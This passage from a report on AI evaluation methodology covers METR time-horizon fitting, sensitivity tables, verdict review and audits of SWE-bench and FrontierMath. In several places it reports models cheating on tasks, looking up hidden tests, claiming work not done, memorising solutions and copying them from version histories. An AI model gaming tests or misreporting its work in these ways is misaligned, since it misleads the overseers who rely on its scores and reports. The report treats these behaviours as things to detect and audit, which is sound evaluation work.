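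The calculation starts with the length of each task. If people have completed the task under timed conditions, METR takes the geometric mean of their times. For two people who took one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is √(1 × 4), or two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. METR estimates that ordinary averages would make task lengths about 25% longer. If nobody has completed the task, a researcher estimates its length.

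METR then assumes that a model's chance of success falls with task length along an S-shaped logistic curve. METR writes the curve with logarithms, but this form is equivalent:

- Predicted success rate P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply the curve falls. When t equals h, the predicted success rate is 50%, whatever the value of β. For a model with a time horizon of 10 hours and β = 1, the curve predicts a success rate of 91% on one-hour tasks and 20% on 40-hour tasks. With β = 0.5, the curve is flatter, and the rates are 76% and 33%.

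For each AI model, a program searches for the values of h and β that make the observed results most likely. It does this by maximising a weighted sum over all tasks:

- Sum of w × (S × log P + (1 − S) × log(1 − P))

S is the model's observed success rate on a task. The sum drops sharply if the curve confidently predicts success and the model fails, or the reverse. The task's weight, w, is 1 divided by the square root of the number of tasks in its family. In a family of 16, each task has a weight of 1/4, so the whole family counts as much as four unrelated tasks. This is a compromise between counting all 16 fully and counting the family as a single task. METR found that leaving out these weights changes the time horizons by less than 10%.

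METR uses a bootstrap to calculate the confidence interval. It randomly draws task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts within those tasks, allowing repeats at each step. It recalculates the weights, fits a new curve and repeats the process many times. The middle 95% of the resulting time horizons form the interval.

These intervals are wide. METR gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, the estimate is about 12 hours, and *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest, because the same tasks tend to be hard for different models. But METR still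 sees little point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% better than the previous best.

### The 80% time horizon

Many users need a model to succeed more than half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% time horizon. It comes from the same curve. If the predicted success rate is 0.8, then (t / h)^β must equal 1/4, which gives:

- 80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

If a model's 50% time horizon is 10 hours, its 80% time horizon is 2.5 hours when β is 1 and 37.5 minutes when β is 0.5. Two models with the same 50% time horizon can therefore differ fourfold in their 80% time horizons.

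The 80% figure isn't an independent measurement, because the curve has only two adjustable values. If a model gets better at very long tasks and stays the same on short ones, the curve flattens, and the 80% time horizon can fall even though the model isn't worse at anything. METR would prefer a more flexible curve but doesn't have enough tasks to fit one reliably.

Higher success rates are even harder to measure. According to METR, some work is worth automating only if a model succeeds at least 98% of the time. To calculate a 99% time horizon, METR would need about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task lengths, with scoring errors well below 1%. If 2% of the tasks were broken, no model could score above 98%, so every model's measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

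### The penalty that METR removed

Until 3 March 2026, METR's program fitted each curve by maximising 10 times the weighted sum minus β², instead of simply choosing the most likely curve. Subtracting β² penalised steep curves, so all the curves were slightly too flat.

The penalty's effect on a time horizon depends on whether most of the evidence lies above or below 50% success. A strong model passes most of METR's tasks, so the data mainly determine the part of the curve above 50%. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of two-hour tasks. If β is 1, the curve falls to 50% at 8 hours. If β is 0.9, it falls more slowly and reaches 50% at about 9.3 hours. The penalty therefore lengthened the time horizons of strong models. For weak models, most of the evidence is below 50%, and the flatter curve made their time horizons too short. The penalty also lowered the 80% time horizons of nearly all models.

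METR made the penalty negligible by multiplying the weighted sum by 100,000 instead of 10. This correction lowered recent models' 50% time horizons by up to 20% without changing any verdicts.

### Other ways to fit the same verdicts

After finding this mistake, METR tested how much other choices matter. It focused on Claude Opus 4.6, which had the longest time horizon at the time, so its estimate depended most on the assumptions.

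The logistic curve is too sensitive to failures on easy tasks. It may predict that a strong model will pass a very short task 99.9% of the time. If the model passes only 90% of such tasks, perhaps through careless mistakes, the program flattens the whole curve to make those failures less improbable. METR demonstrated this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to passes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% time horizon almost doubled.

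METR therefore tried about ten alternatives. One gives all AI models the same slope. Another caps the predicted success rate at 99.5%, so that an occasional failure on an easy task is less surprising. Others use differently shaped curves, or no fixed shape, such as a rolling average over tasks of similar length. For Opus 4.6, the highest 50% estimate was about 1.5 times the lowest, and the 80% estimates differed by a factor of two.

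To see which curve predicts best, METR repeatedly left out one family of tasks, fitted each curve to the other families and compared its predictions with the results on the missing one. The version with the same slope for all AI models did best on both measures of error. That is a good argument for using it, and using it would lower the estimate for Opus 4.6 considerably.

The choice of tasks matters at least as much. About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so a model might have seen them in training. Removing them changes most models' 50% time horizons by only 5% to 10%, but lowers Opus 4.6's by 40%. That difference is almost five hours, and nearly all of it comes from RE-Bench, a set of five AI research tasks. On four of them, Opus 4.5 passed 0% to 50% of its attempts, while Opus 4.6 passed 86% to 100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on the public tasks, and METR considers the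 results legitimate. Opus 4.6 also does well on other tasks where the goal is to optimise something.

The task lengths are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual completion times are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' guesses within a factor of four. The tasks with the longest estimates are likely to be the ones METR overestimated most, which makes the strongest models' time horizons too long. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowers recent models' time horizons by 10% to 15%.

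METR also tried a method called SIMEX, which adds more random error to the task lengths, measures how the time horizon changes and extrapolates back to estimate the time horizon without error. The estimate is rough. Adding about as much error as the data already contain sometimes had no effect and sometimes more than doubled the time horizon.

The table shows the results for Opus 4.6. METR doesn't state every figure, so some of the approximate values are calculated from the percentage changes it reports.

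| Analysis of the same attempts | 50% time horizon | 80% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Standard curve, all tasks | 11 h 59 min | about 1 h 10 min |
| Same slope for all AI models | about 8 h 20 min | about 1 h 35 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min | about 50 min |
| Task lengths adjusted for error (SIMEX) | 7 h 38 min | 1 h 16 min |
| Private tasks only, adjusted for error | 5 h 20 min | 1 h 1 min |

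All the 50% figures are within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR concludes that task selection creates more uncertainty than the analysis does. But every alternative in the table lowers the 50% estimate. Most of METR's checks suggest that 12 hours is too high, but a reader who sees only the interval might think the true figure could as easily be 40 hours as 6.

### Which conclusions survive

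Outside researchers have questioned whether equal proportional increases in a time horizon represent equal progress. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) used results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems to fit a flexible curve relating human completion time to difficulty for AI. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Fithian's estimates also predicted held-out results better, and he recommends publishing diagnostic plots with every time horizon so that readers can see bends in the curve.

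These details seem to affect the estimated speed of progress less than they affect any single estimate. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an outside analysis, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The confidence intervals became 14% wider, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time, the time it takes the best models' time horizon to double, changed by less than 10% in every variation. This is because an error that affects all task lengths equally shifts every model's time horizon by the same factor and leaves the growth rate unchanged.

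In the same analysis, including people's failed attempts raised the time horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that someone gives up on after six hours probably takes longer than that. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Both positions are reasonable, and the choice between them changes the figures more than the March correction did. The doubling time could still be wrong if the people who attempted the harder tasks were also more skilled, because the error would then grow with task length. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

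In November 2026, METR published an update that addressed the shortage of long tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended tasks. Some abilities continued to grow exponentially, but the models were weaker at work that needs judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't consider any of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

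These results are a good reason not to assume that a time horizon for coding applies to other work. METR had already found that time horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. The November update by Kinniment and colleagues includes a section on robustness checks and an appendix of time-horizon diagnostics, the kind of material Fithian recommends.

### When the attempts themselves differ

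The figures for Opus 4.6 all came from the same set of attempts, but scores can also differ because the model was run with a different harness. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive environments that people can solve without special training. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is the same for all providers, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness, which uses features designed by OpenAI to manage what the model keeps in context during a long attempt.

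The gap of 37 percentage points comes from the different attempts the two harnesses produced, not from how those attempts were scored. An evaluator who isn't sure where a difference comes from can apply both scoring methods to the same stored attempts. If two sets of attempts are scored the same way, any remaining difference between them must come from the harness, other settings or chance.

Both ARC-AGI-3 scores can be useful. The foundation treats 62.7% as the figure for comparing models, and Epoch AI also considers a standard harness sufficient for comparisons. Epoch AI recommends using the leading products built around a model to find out the most it can do, but warns that adapting a harness to each model risks tuning the harness to the benchmark. The software interface to a model can also affect its score. Epoch AI notes that the developer MiniMax reported a 23-point difference on τ-bench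 between its own interface and the standard one.

### Making a sensitivity table

A sensitivity table shows how the result changes when the evaluator makes other defensible choices. METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol are a simple example, since they differ only in how METR treats cheating.

The evaluator should list the choices before seeing the results. A choice belongs on the list if a competent colleague could have decided differently, for example about refusals, doubtful tasks or the shape of a curve. The list should leave out known mistakes, such as letting empty answers pass, because including them would only make the result look more uncertain than it is.

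Scoring choices that change what the headline figure measures need a separate table. The mean success rate and the share of tasks solved in all three attempts are both correct, but they measure different things, so the difference between them isn't uncertainty.

The evaluator then recalculates the result for each choice from the stored verdicts and their recorded reasons. The effects of these choices can reinforce each other, so if there are only a few dozen combinations, it is best to calculate the result for every one.

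Suppose models A and B each make three attempts at 100 tasks. A passes 168 of its 300 attempts and refuses 12. B passes 172 and cheats on another 6. Reviewers have doubts about ten of the tasks. On those ten, A passes 12 of its 30 attempts and B passes 21, and neither model refuses or cheats.

| Choice | Model A | Model B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks; refusals and cheating count as failures | 56.0% | 57.3% | B |
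| Leave out refusals | 58.3% | 57.3% | A |
| Leave out cheating attempts | 56.0% | 58.5% | B |
| Count cheating as success | 56.0% | 59.3% | B |
| Leave out the ten doubtful tasks | 57.8% | 55.9% | A |
| Range over all 12 combinations | 56.0% to 60.5% | 55.9% to 59.3% | Each in 6 of 12 |

The 12 combinations come from two ways to treat refusals, three ways to treat cheating and two sets of tasks. Each model leads in half of them, so the evaluator can't say which is better, even before considering chance. If B had led in all 12, the evaluator could have reported that the ranking doesn't depend on these choices.

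The range isn't a confidence interval. It doesn't show how likely any of the figures are, and it doesn't include chance variation, so the standard error of the difference should appear next to it. An evaluator who publishes only one of the rows should say which one and that the order reverses in others.

The doubtful tasks are the first thing to investigate, because leaving them out moves the difference between the models by 3.2 percentage points, more than any other single choice in the table. Two experts could probably review the ten tasks in a day or two. If they find that all ten are sound, the row that excludes them can be removed, and B would then lead in five of the six remaining combinations.

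## Reviewing scores and auditing benchmarks

Experts who review a doubtful task need to see what each model did on it and how the scorer reached its verdicts. If the evaluator kept only the verdicts, the experts would have to run the models again, and new attempts can't show whether the old ones received the right verdict.

### What to store

For each attempt, a reviewer who wasn't involved in the evaluation needs the records in this table. The right column shows what each record can reveal about the invoice task.

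| Record | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| Transcript, including the exact instructions and the reason the attempt ended | Whether the model worked out the repair or looked up the hidden totals |
| Final state, including the changed program, the stored invoices and cause.txt | Whether the repair also works on invoices that the tests left out |
| Scorer code, tests, reference answers and settings, in the version used | Whether a check required something the instructions didn't mention |
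| Full output of the tests and the model grader | Whether the grader misunderstood the explanation, or a program misread the grader's reply |
| Result of each check, with the reason for the verdict | Whether the model failed because of the repair or the explanation |

The records should also include the harness settings, because two evaluators rarely run the same benchmark in the same way. Epoch AI compared four public software packages that run GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. Each package used different prompt wording, and the default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1.

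An evaluator's settings may also fail to reach the model. Epoch AI found that one provider of an open OpenAI model didn't receive the requested reasoning effort from the service that forwarded the requests, so the model performed the same at all three levels. Evaluators should therefore record the provider's name and the number of tokens used. If a run at high effort used no more tokens than one at low effort, the setting probably had no effect.

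Stored answers can also save a lot of work when a grader is faulty, because evaluators can regrade them instead of running the models again. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the organisation found a fault in January 2026 in its grader for one problem of FrontierMath, its benchmark of very difficult mathematics. It regraded the stored answers, and five model settings gained a correct answer.

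### Reviewing a sample of verdicts

With these records, a small team can check a published score in a few days. The following procedure works for most agent benchmarks.

1. Draw one random sample from the passes and another from the fails.
2. Hide the verdict, the scorer's output and the name of the model.
3. Have two reviewers judge each attempt separately against the instructions and write down their reasons.
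4. If they disagree, have a third person decide. If the instructions allow both judgements, repair the task.
5. Compare the result with the scorer's verdict and look for the cause of every difference.
6. Record each changed verdict. If the cause could affect other attempts, fix the scorer and score all of them again.

The reviewers shouldn't see the verdict first because it can easily influence them. A person who knows that the tests failed will look for a mistake and may find a harmless one. An entry in the record of changes could be as short as this:

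> We changed attempt 212 on the invoice task from fail to pass. The grader had rejected the explanation "cuts each line to whole cents" because the word "rounding" was missing, but both reviewers accepted it. We clarified the grader's directions and regraded all 40 stored explanations, which changed two other verdicts.

### How many attempts to read

If 5% of a scorer's verdicts are wrong, the chance that 60 randomly chosen attempts all have correct verdicts is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. Reviewers who read 60 randomly chosen attempts and find no error can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 5%.

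For other sample sizes, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives a good approximation. An error-free sample of 300 puts the error rate below about 1%, while an error-free sample of 20 only puts it below about 14% (the approximation gives 15%).

One error among the 60 raises the upper limit on the scorer's error rate to 7.7%. To keep the limit below 5% despite one error, the evaluator has to read 93 attempts and should choose that number in advance. An evaluator who plans to read 60 and continues to 93 only after finding an error would accept a scorer with a 5% error rate about 7% of the time, more often than the stated confidence allows.

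This arithmetic assumes that the reviewers notice every wrong verdict. If they notice only 80%, 60 attempts without a detected error put the error rate below about 6%. The sample also has to be random. Reading all five attempts at each of 12 tasks is less informative than reading 60 attempts drawn from the whole benchmark, because a faulty task tends to produce the same error every time.

Separate samples of passes and fails are important when most attempts have the same verdict. Suppose a model passes 800 of 1,000 attempts. A random sample of 60 would contain only about 12 fails, and even if all 12 were scored correctly, up to 22% of all the fails could still be scored wrongly. The evaluator therefore reads 60 passes and 60 fails.

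| | Attempts | Errors in the sample of 60 | Estimated errors in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | 800 | 6 (10%) | 80 |
| Fails | 200 | 12 (20%) | 40 |

The corrected number of passes is 800 − 80 + 40 = 760, so the score falls from 80% to 76%. With samples of this size, the corrected score could plausibly be from about 70% to 82%. An evaluator who read only the fails would have found the 40 false fails, missed the 80 false passes and raised the score to 84%.

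### Reading transcripts with language models

People can't read all 25,000 attempts in a large comparison, so evaluators use language models to find the ones worth reading. Docent, from the research lab Transluce, and Inspect Scout, which works with UK AISI's Inspect, apply the same question to every stored transcript. An evaluator might ask whether the agent looked for the hidden tests or claimed to have done work it hadn't. METR also uses language models to flag suspected cheating for its staff to review.

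A model that only reads the transcript may not be able to tell whether a repair works. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro in which the company therefore gave its "investigator agents" access to each task's program files. The agents could run the tests, look at nearby code and study how earlier attempts had failed. They investigated each task several times, and a researcher then read the summaries and made the final decision.

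In the same audit, experienced engineers also reviewed the 286 tasks, which gives some evidence of how accurate this approach is. The agents and the researcher judged 200 of the tasks broken, while the engineers judged 249 broken. The two groups' judgements of what was wrong overlapped in 74% of cases. They differed most on tests that check too little. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while the agents and the researcher found it in only 4.1%. OpenAI concludes that its agents found the same broad kinds of fault but undercounted them.

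This is encouraging evidence for using such agents to sort tasks, but it doesn't show how many faults the agents miss, because an automated filter had already flagged all 286 tasks. The engineers may also have expected to find faults, since they worked only on flagged tasks and could see the automatic analysis after forming their own judgement. Mixing in some unflagged tasks would have shown whether the engineers were too quick to call a task broken and how often the filter missed faults.

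When errors are rare, even a good tool will raise many false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of 25,000 verdicts are wrong, and a tool flags 80% of the wrong verdicts and 5% of the correct ones. It finds 800 errors, misses 200 and raises 1,200 false alarms, so 40% of its flags are correct. People therefore have to check its flags and a sample of the unflagged attempts, as in a review for cheating.

### Three audits of well-known benchmarks

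Reviewing individual verdicts can raise the broader question of how many of a benchmark's tasks are sound. In 2026, OpenAI and Epoch AI published audits of three benchmarks whose scores developers often quote when they release a model. The audits selected tasks in different ways, so their results aren't directly comparable.

| Benchmark | Tasks reviewed in depth | How the auditor chose them | Faulty tasks | Share of the whole benchmark |
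|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 of 500 | A strong model didn't solve them consistently | 82 | At least 16.4% |
| SWE-bench Pro, public set | 286 of 731 | An automated filter flagged them | 200 (agents) or 249 (engineers) | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| FrontierMath | Review of the whole benchmark (350) | No selection | 147 | 42% |

### Why 59.4% isn't the error rate of SWE-bench Verified

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, with three engineers per task, and OpenAI kept 500. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains why OpenAI re-examined those tasks. The best published score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks.

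OpenAI selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task independently, and another team checked every fault any of them reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

In 49 of the 82, the tests required details of the solution that a programmer had no reason to choose. One task is to change a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs so that it uses type hints, the notes in which programmers state what kind of value a variable holds. The tests load a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the task description, so correct solutions that use another name fail.

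In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for work that the description didn't request. One task involves a function in the mathematics package SymPy that solves equations in modular arithmetic. The description asks the model only to add a missing solution, zero, but the developers had fixed three problems at once, and the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix but failed the tests for the other two problems. The remaining 7 tasks had various other faults.

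The 59.4% figure applies only to the 138 tasks. Tests that reject correct solutions make models fail, so selecting tasks that a model often failed also selected many of the faulty ones. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the full set, which is a minimum because OpenAI didn't review the other 362 tasks in this audit. This minimum is well above an earlier estimate of 5% to 10%, which still appears on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, although the page now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

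The selection also made false passes hard to find. If a task's tests accept almost any repair, models pass it easily, so it would never have been among the 138. Yu and colleagues looked at repairs that had passed and found 26 tasks in the same benchmark with inadequate tests. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), project maintainers also mainly reviewed passes and would have rejected about half of them.

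The OpenAI audit also casts some doubt, at least for difficult tasks, on METR's assumption that the maintainers would have rejected every change that failed the tests. If the tests wrongly rejected some good changes, METR's scores for the models are slightly too low. But a faulty test matters only if the agent's solution was otherwise correct, so we can't tell from the 82 faulty tasks how many verdicts were wrong.

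### Evidence that models had seen the answers

Some models have passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, including 31 that OpenAI reports GPT-5.2 solved. In one, from the web framework Django, the tests require a parameter called edit_only that the description doesn't clearly specify. The model's reasoning shows that it remembered this parameter from a later version of Django.

To look for more evidence, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task. GPT-5 had the task's description, official solution and tests, and could change its approach over 15 turns. A model judge rated how much specific information each reply revealed, and another judge checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much to the other model. OpenAI's staff reviewed the strongest examples by hand. Given only a task's identification number, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the description and the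 official solution, including the line numbers. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced parts of solutions.

The examples prove that the models had seen some of the tasks, but OpenAI doesn't report how many. Memorisation and overly strict tests compound each other, because a model that has seen the official solution knows which function name the tests expect. If the 82 faulty tasks can't be passed from their descriptions alone, a model that hasn't seen the solutions can't score above 83.6%. Some of these tasks may be extremely difficult rather than impossible, so this limit is approximate, but a much higher score would be a reason to suspect memorised solutions.

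OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. That recommendation lasted less than five months.

### SWE-bench Pro

Scale AI built SWE-bench Pro to be harder and to reduce the chance that models had seen the solutions. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then examined these tasks, starting with an automated filter that read the instructions, tests and models' attempts. The filter flagged 286 tasks for two deeper reviews.

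Five engineers reviewed each flagged task. They formed their own opinion from the description, the tests and the official solution before looking at the automatic analysis and the transcripts. Where they disagreed or were unsure, someone investigated further. OpenAI combined the two reviews and estimated that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

The 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag received no deeper review. If 5% of them were broken, the engineers' count would rise by about 22 tasks, from 34% to 37% of the benchmark.

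Models can pass some broken tasks. The best score, 80.3%, is about 587 tasks passed, but the engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones, or at least 56 by the agents' count. Some of these passes probably came from tests that accept incomplete work, and others from lucky guesses or memory. Faults can therefore raise a score as well as lower it, so dividing the score by the share of sound tasks won't correct it.

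*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports on an independent audit of the whole set that found 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable because of ambiguities or overly narrow tests. OpenAI's total also includes tasks whose tests check too little, which doesn't make a task unsolvable. Without the tasks where this was the main fault, OpenAI's two counts fall to about 23% and 25%, close to the upper end of the independent estimate.

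Datacurve, a company with a rival benchmark called DeepSWE, checked SWE-bench Pro's verdicts instead of its tasks. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Datacurve found that the scorer was wrong on roughly a third of the attempts the company reviewed. This is a much stronger claim than saying a third of the tasks are faulty, because a faulty task can still produce correct verdicts. Datacurve used a language model to decide which verdicts were wrong, so its figure includes that model's errors.

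### The maintainers' side

Scale AI's description of the benchmark differs from what the auditors found. In *SWE-Bench Pro Public*, the company says its preparation of the tasks keeps the original technical challenge "while ensuring solvability". Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro*, a newer page from the same company, criticizes earlier benchmarks because their creators often removed ambiguous or underspecified problems. The LessWrong writer reported the faults on the project's public page and received no reply.

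Scale has a point about ambiguity, because real bug reports are often vague and a good programmer has to work out what the writer meant. OpenAI allowed for this by having its agents look for clues in nearby code before calling a description underspecified. But a test that accepts only one function name doesn't measure how well a model handles ambiguity, because the model can't work out the name through good judgement.

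The maintainers of the original SWE-bench have been more active, at least on technical faults. Epoch AI notes that they have fixed many problems with the software environments. Epoch AI still leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified because they don't run reliably on its computers, and it publishes an estimate of the small effect this has on the score.

### FrontierMath

Epoch AI audited its own benchmark, FrontierMath, which consists of original problems that can take a research mathematician hours or days. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, and the scorer checks the answer. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that it believed most of the flags were right. It said people would review the problems thoroughly before it published new scores.

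A month later, the share had grown to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists the changes.

| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 (the most difficult) | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

The errors were about as common in the most difficult tier (38%) as in the others (43%). Unlike the 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified, the 42% figure describes the full benchmark, because Epoch AI reviewed all of it. The true rate could still be higher if the review missed some errors.

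Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the errors "small but critical" and reports that all scores rose on the corrected version, but the models' ranking stayed similar. A small mistake in a problem can make a correct answer fail. For example, in one public problem that Epoch AI had corrected earlier, several models had correctly answered the question as written, but the question itself contained a mistake.

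If every error had this effect, a perfect mathematician would have scored only about 57% on the old version of Tiers 1 to 3. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on that version, which may have been close to the highest score possible. Forecasters who used the scores to estimate how much mathematics was still beyond the models could have been badly wrong, though the errors would have mattered little for comparing models by rank.

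### What the auditors had to gain

OpenAI sells coding models, so it benefits if people blame the benchmark when its models fail. The Stack's *OpenAI wants new AI benchmarks to replace Scale's "broken" tests* notes that OpenAI announced its SWE-bench Pro audit as it released GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also chose which models to test for memorised solutions and used its own agents for much of the SWE-bench Pro review.

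The findings still deserve to be taken seriously. OpenAI criticised a benchmark it had created and then withdrew one of its own recommendations, which is embarrassing for any company. The tasks are public, so others can check OpenAI's examples, and the independent audit broadly agrees. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro for a different reason, after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' version histories.

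Epoch AI had a reason to protect its benchmark's reputation, so its finding of so many errors is credible. But OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI commissioned and owns the 300 core problems, and that Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Many of the mathematicians who wrote problems didn't know about the arrangement, and Epoch AI acknowledged that it should have been more open with them.

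The agreement also limits who can check the audit. Epoch AI can't share the problems and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission. Readers can look at the public problems, but for the rest they have to trust Epoch AI that 42% were wrong and that the new versions are right.

### Openness and secrecy

Publishing tasks and scorers lets outsiders find mistakes, and the SWE-bench audits show how useful this is. However, published tasks and solutions can end up in training data. Keeping them secret protects scores from memorisation but means fewer people can find errors.

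Making a benchmark's tasks public doesn't guarantee that anyone checks them carefully. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and its audit of the benchmark 18 months later. Epoch AI announced FrontierMath in November 2024, and its review of the errors also came 18 months later. But other researchers had found some of the faults in SWE-bench Verified earlier because its tasks were public.

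One compromise is to publish examples and keep the rest private. Epoch AI has published 12 FrontierMath problems with the models' complete attempts at them, so outsiders can check the prompt, the tools and the answer format. Outsiders can't tell from these examples whether the private problems are sound, and 12 would be far too few to estimate the private problems' error rate even if Epoch AI had chosen them at random.

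An evaluator can also withhold part of a benchmark from a developer that has the rest. When Epoch AI published *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1 to 3, but the solutions to only 237. In Tier 4, it had 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions. If this access had helped the model, it should have done better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had.

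| GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI had the solutions | Epoch AI held the solutions back |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The differences go in opposite directions, and Epoch AI found neither statistically significant. This is only slightly reassuring, because with just 53 problems held back, the advantage in Tiers 1 to 3 could plausibly be anything from about −5 to +25 percentage points. A larger private set would make the test more useful, and the two sets need to be equally difficult.

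Scale AI also divided SWE-bench Pro by source. The public set comes from projects with "copyleft" licences, which require anyone who distributes a modified version to release it under the same terms. Scale AI hopes this will deter developers from training on the code. Another 276 tasks come from the private code of 18 start-ups. OpenAI found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro than in SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete official solution. But licences can't stop a model from finding the solution in the files it receives, as Artificial Analysis discovered. For SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI deletes any version history later than each bug report and blocks access to the internet.

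For public tasks, OpenAI recommends password protection and canary strings. A canary string is a unique piece of text placed in every file of a benchmark so that developers can find the files and remove them from their training data. Both methods depend on cooperation, and one person can defeat them by posting the unprotected tasks elsewhere without the canary string.

OpenAI would like more benchmarks with privately written tasks, such as its own GDPval, for which professionals write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the solutions. This is expensive, and outsiders can't check the private tasks without access. A reasonable arrangement for an important private benchmark would be to publish the scorer and a few examples, let independent experts review a random sample of the private tasks under a confidentiality agreement, and publish old tasks when new ones replace them. The experts should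 report how many tasks they read and how many errors they found, so that readers can calculate a limit on the error rate as they would for a sample of attempts.

### What reporting standards ask for

Standards for evaluation reports are meant to give readers enough information to judge a score, even when they can't see the tasks. The standards cover different parts of this problem.

NIST's guidance on automated benchmark evaluations applies to language models in general and covers choosing a benchmark, running the test and reporting the results. STREAM, a standard that researchers proposed in 2025, applies to the reports that developers publish with new models and began with tests of chemical and biological risk. Under STREAM, a report should explain what a test measures and why that matters for the risk, how the test was built and scored, how the developer ran the model, how the model and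 any human comparison group performed, and how the developer interpreted the results.

AEF-1, from a group of independent evaluation organisations called the AI Evaluator Forum, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency between an outside evaluator and the developer. A report on a model can describe its scorer perfectly and still mislead readers if the developer could choose which results to publish, so AEF-1 complements standards for describing scorers.

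Epoch AI's notes on xAI's Grok 4 are a good example of both kinds of disclosure. Epoch AI states that xAI paid for the evaluation and provided computing credits, but that Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement and publishes its results whatever they are. It also reports that connection errors affected 8 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems. After these errors, the software went straight to scoring, which usually produced a fail. Grok 4's published score was 2%, or one problem. Readers can calculate that the score would have been 19% if all eight interrupted attempts had passed.

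An auditor should publish the same kind of report. It should state how many tasks the benchmark contains, which ones people reviewed, and how the auditor chose them. If the tasks are public, the auditor should also publish the verdict on every task. For private tasks, the auditor can at least publish the number of faults of each kind and whether they led to false passes or false fails. The auditor should also disclose who paid for the audit, who owns the benchmark, and which of the auditor's products appear on the leaderboard.

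## Versioning scoring code and comparing results over time

When an audit finds faults in a benchmark, the maintainers usually repair it, which makes old and new scores hard to compare. A scorer with different rules measures something different, even if the benchmark keeps its name. Suppose a model scored 60% in March, and its successor scores 66% in June with a corrected scorer. Nobody can tell from those two scores whether the successor is better or the correction added 6 points to every model's score.

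### What identifies a measurement

Two models' scores are comparable only if everything else that could affect them stayed the same. For most agent benchmarks, this means recording seven things. The table shows how a change in each could alter the score on the invoice task and whether the evaluator could still use stored attempts.

| What to record | Example of a change | Are stored attempts still usable? |
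|---|---|---|
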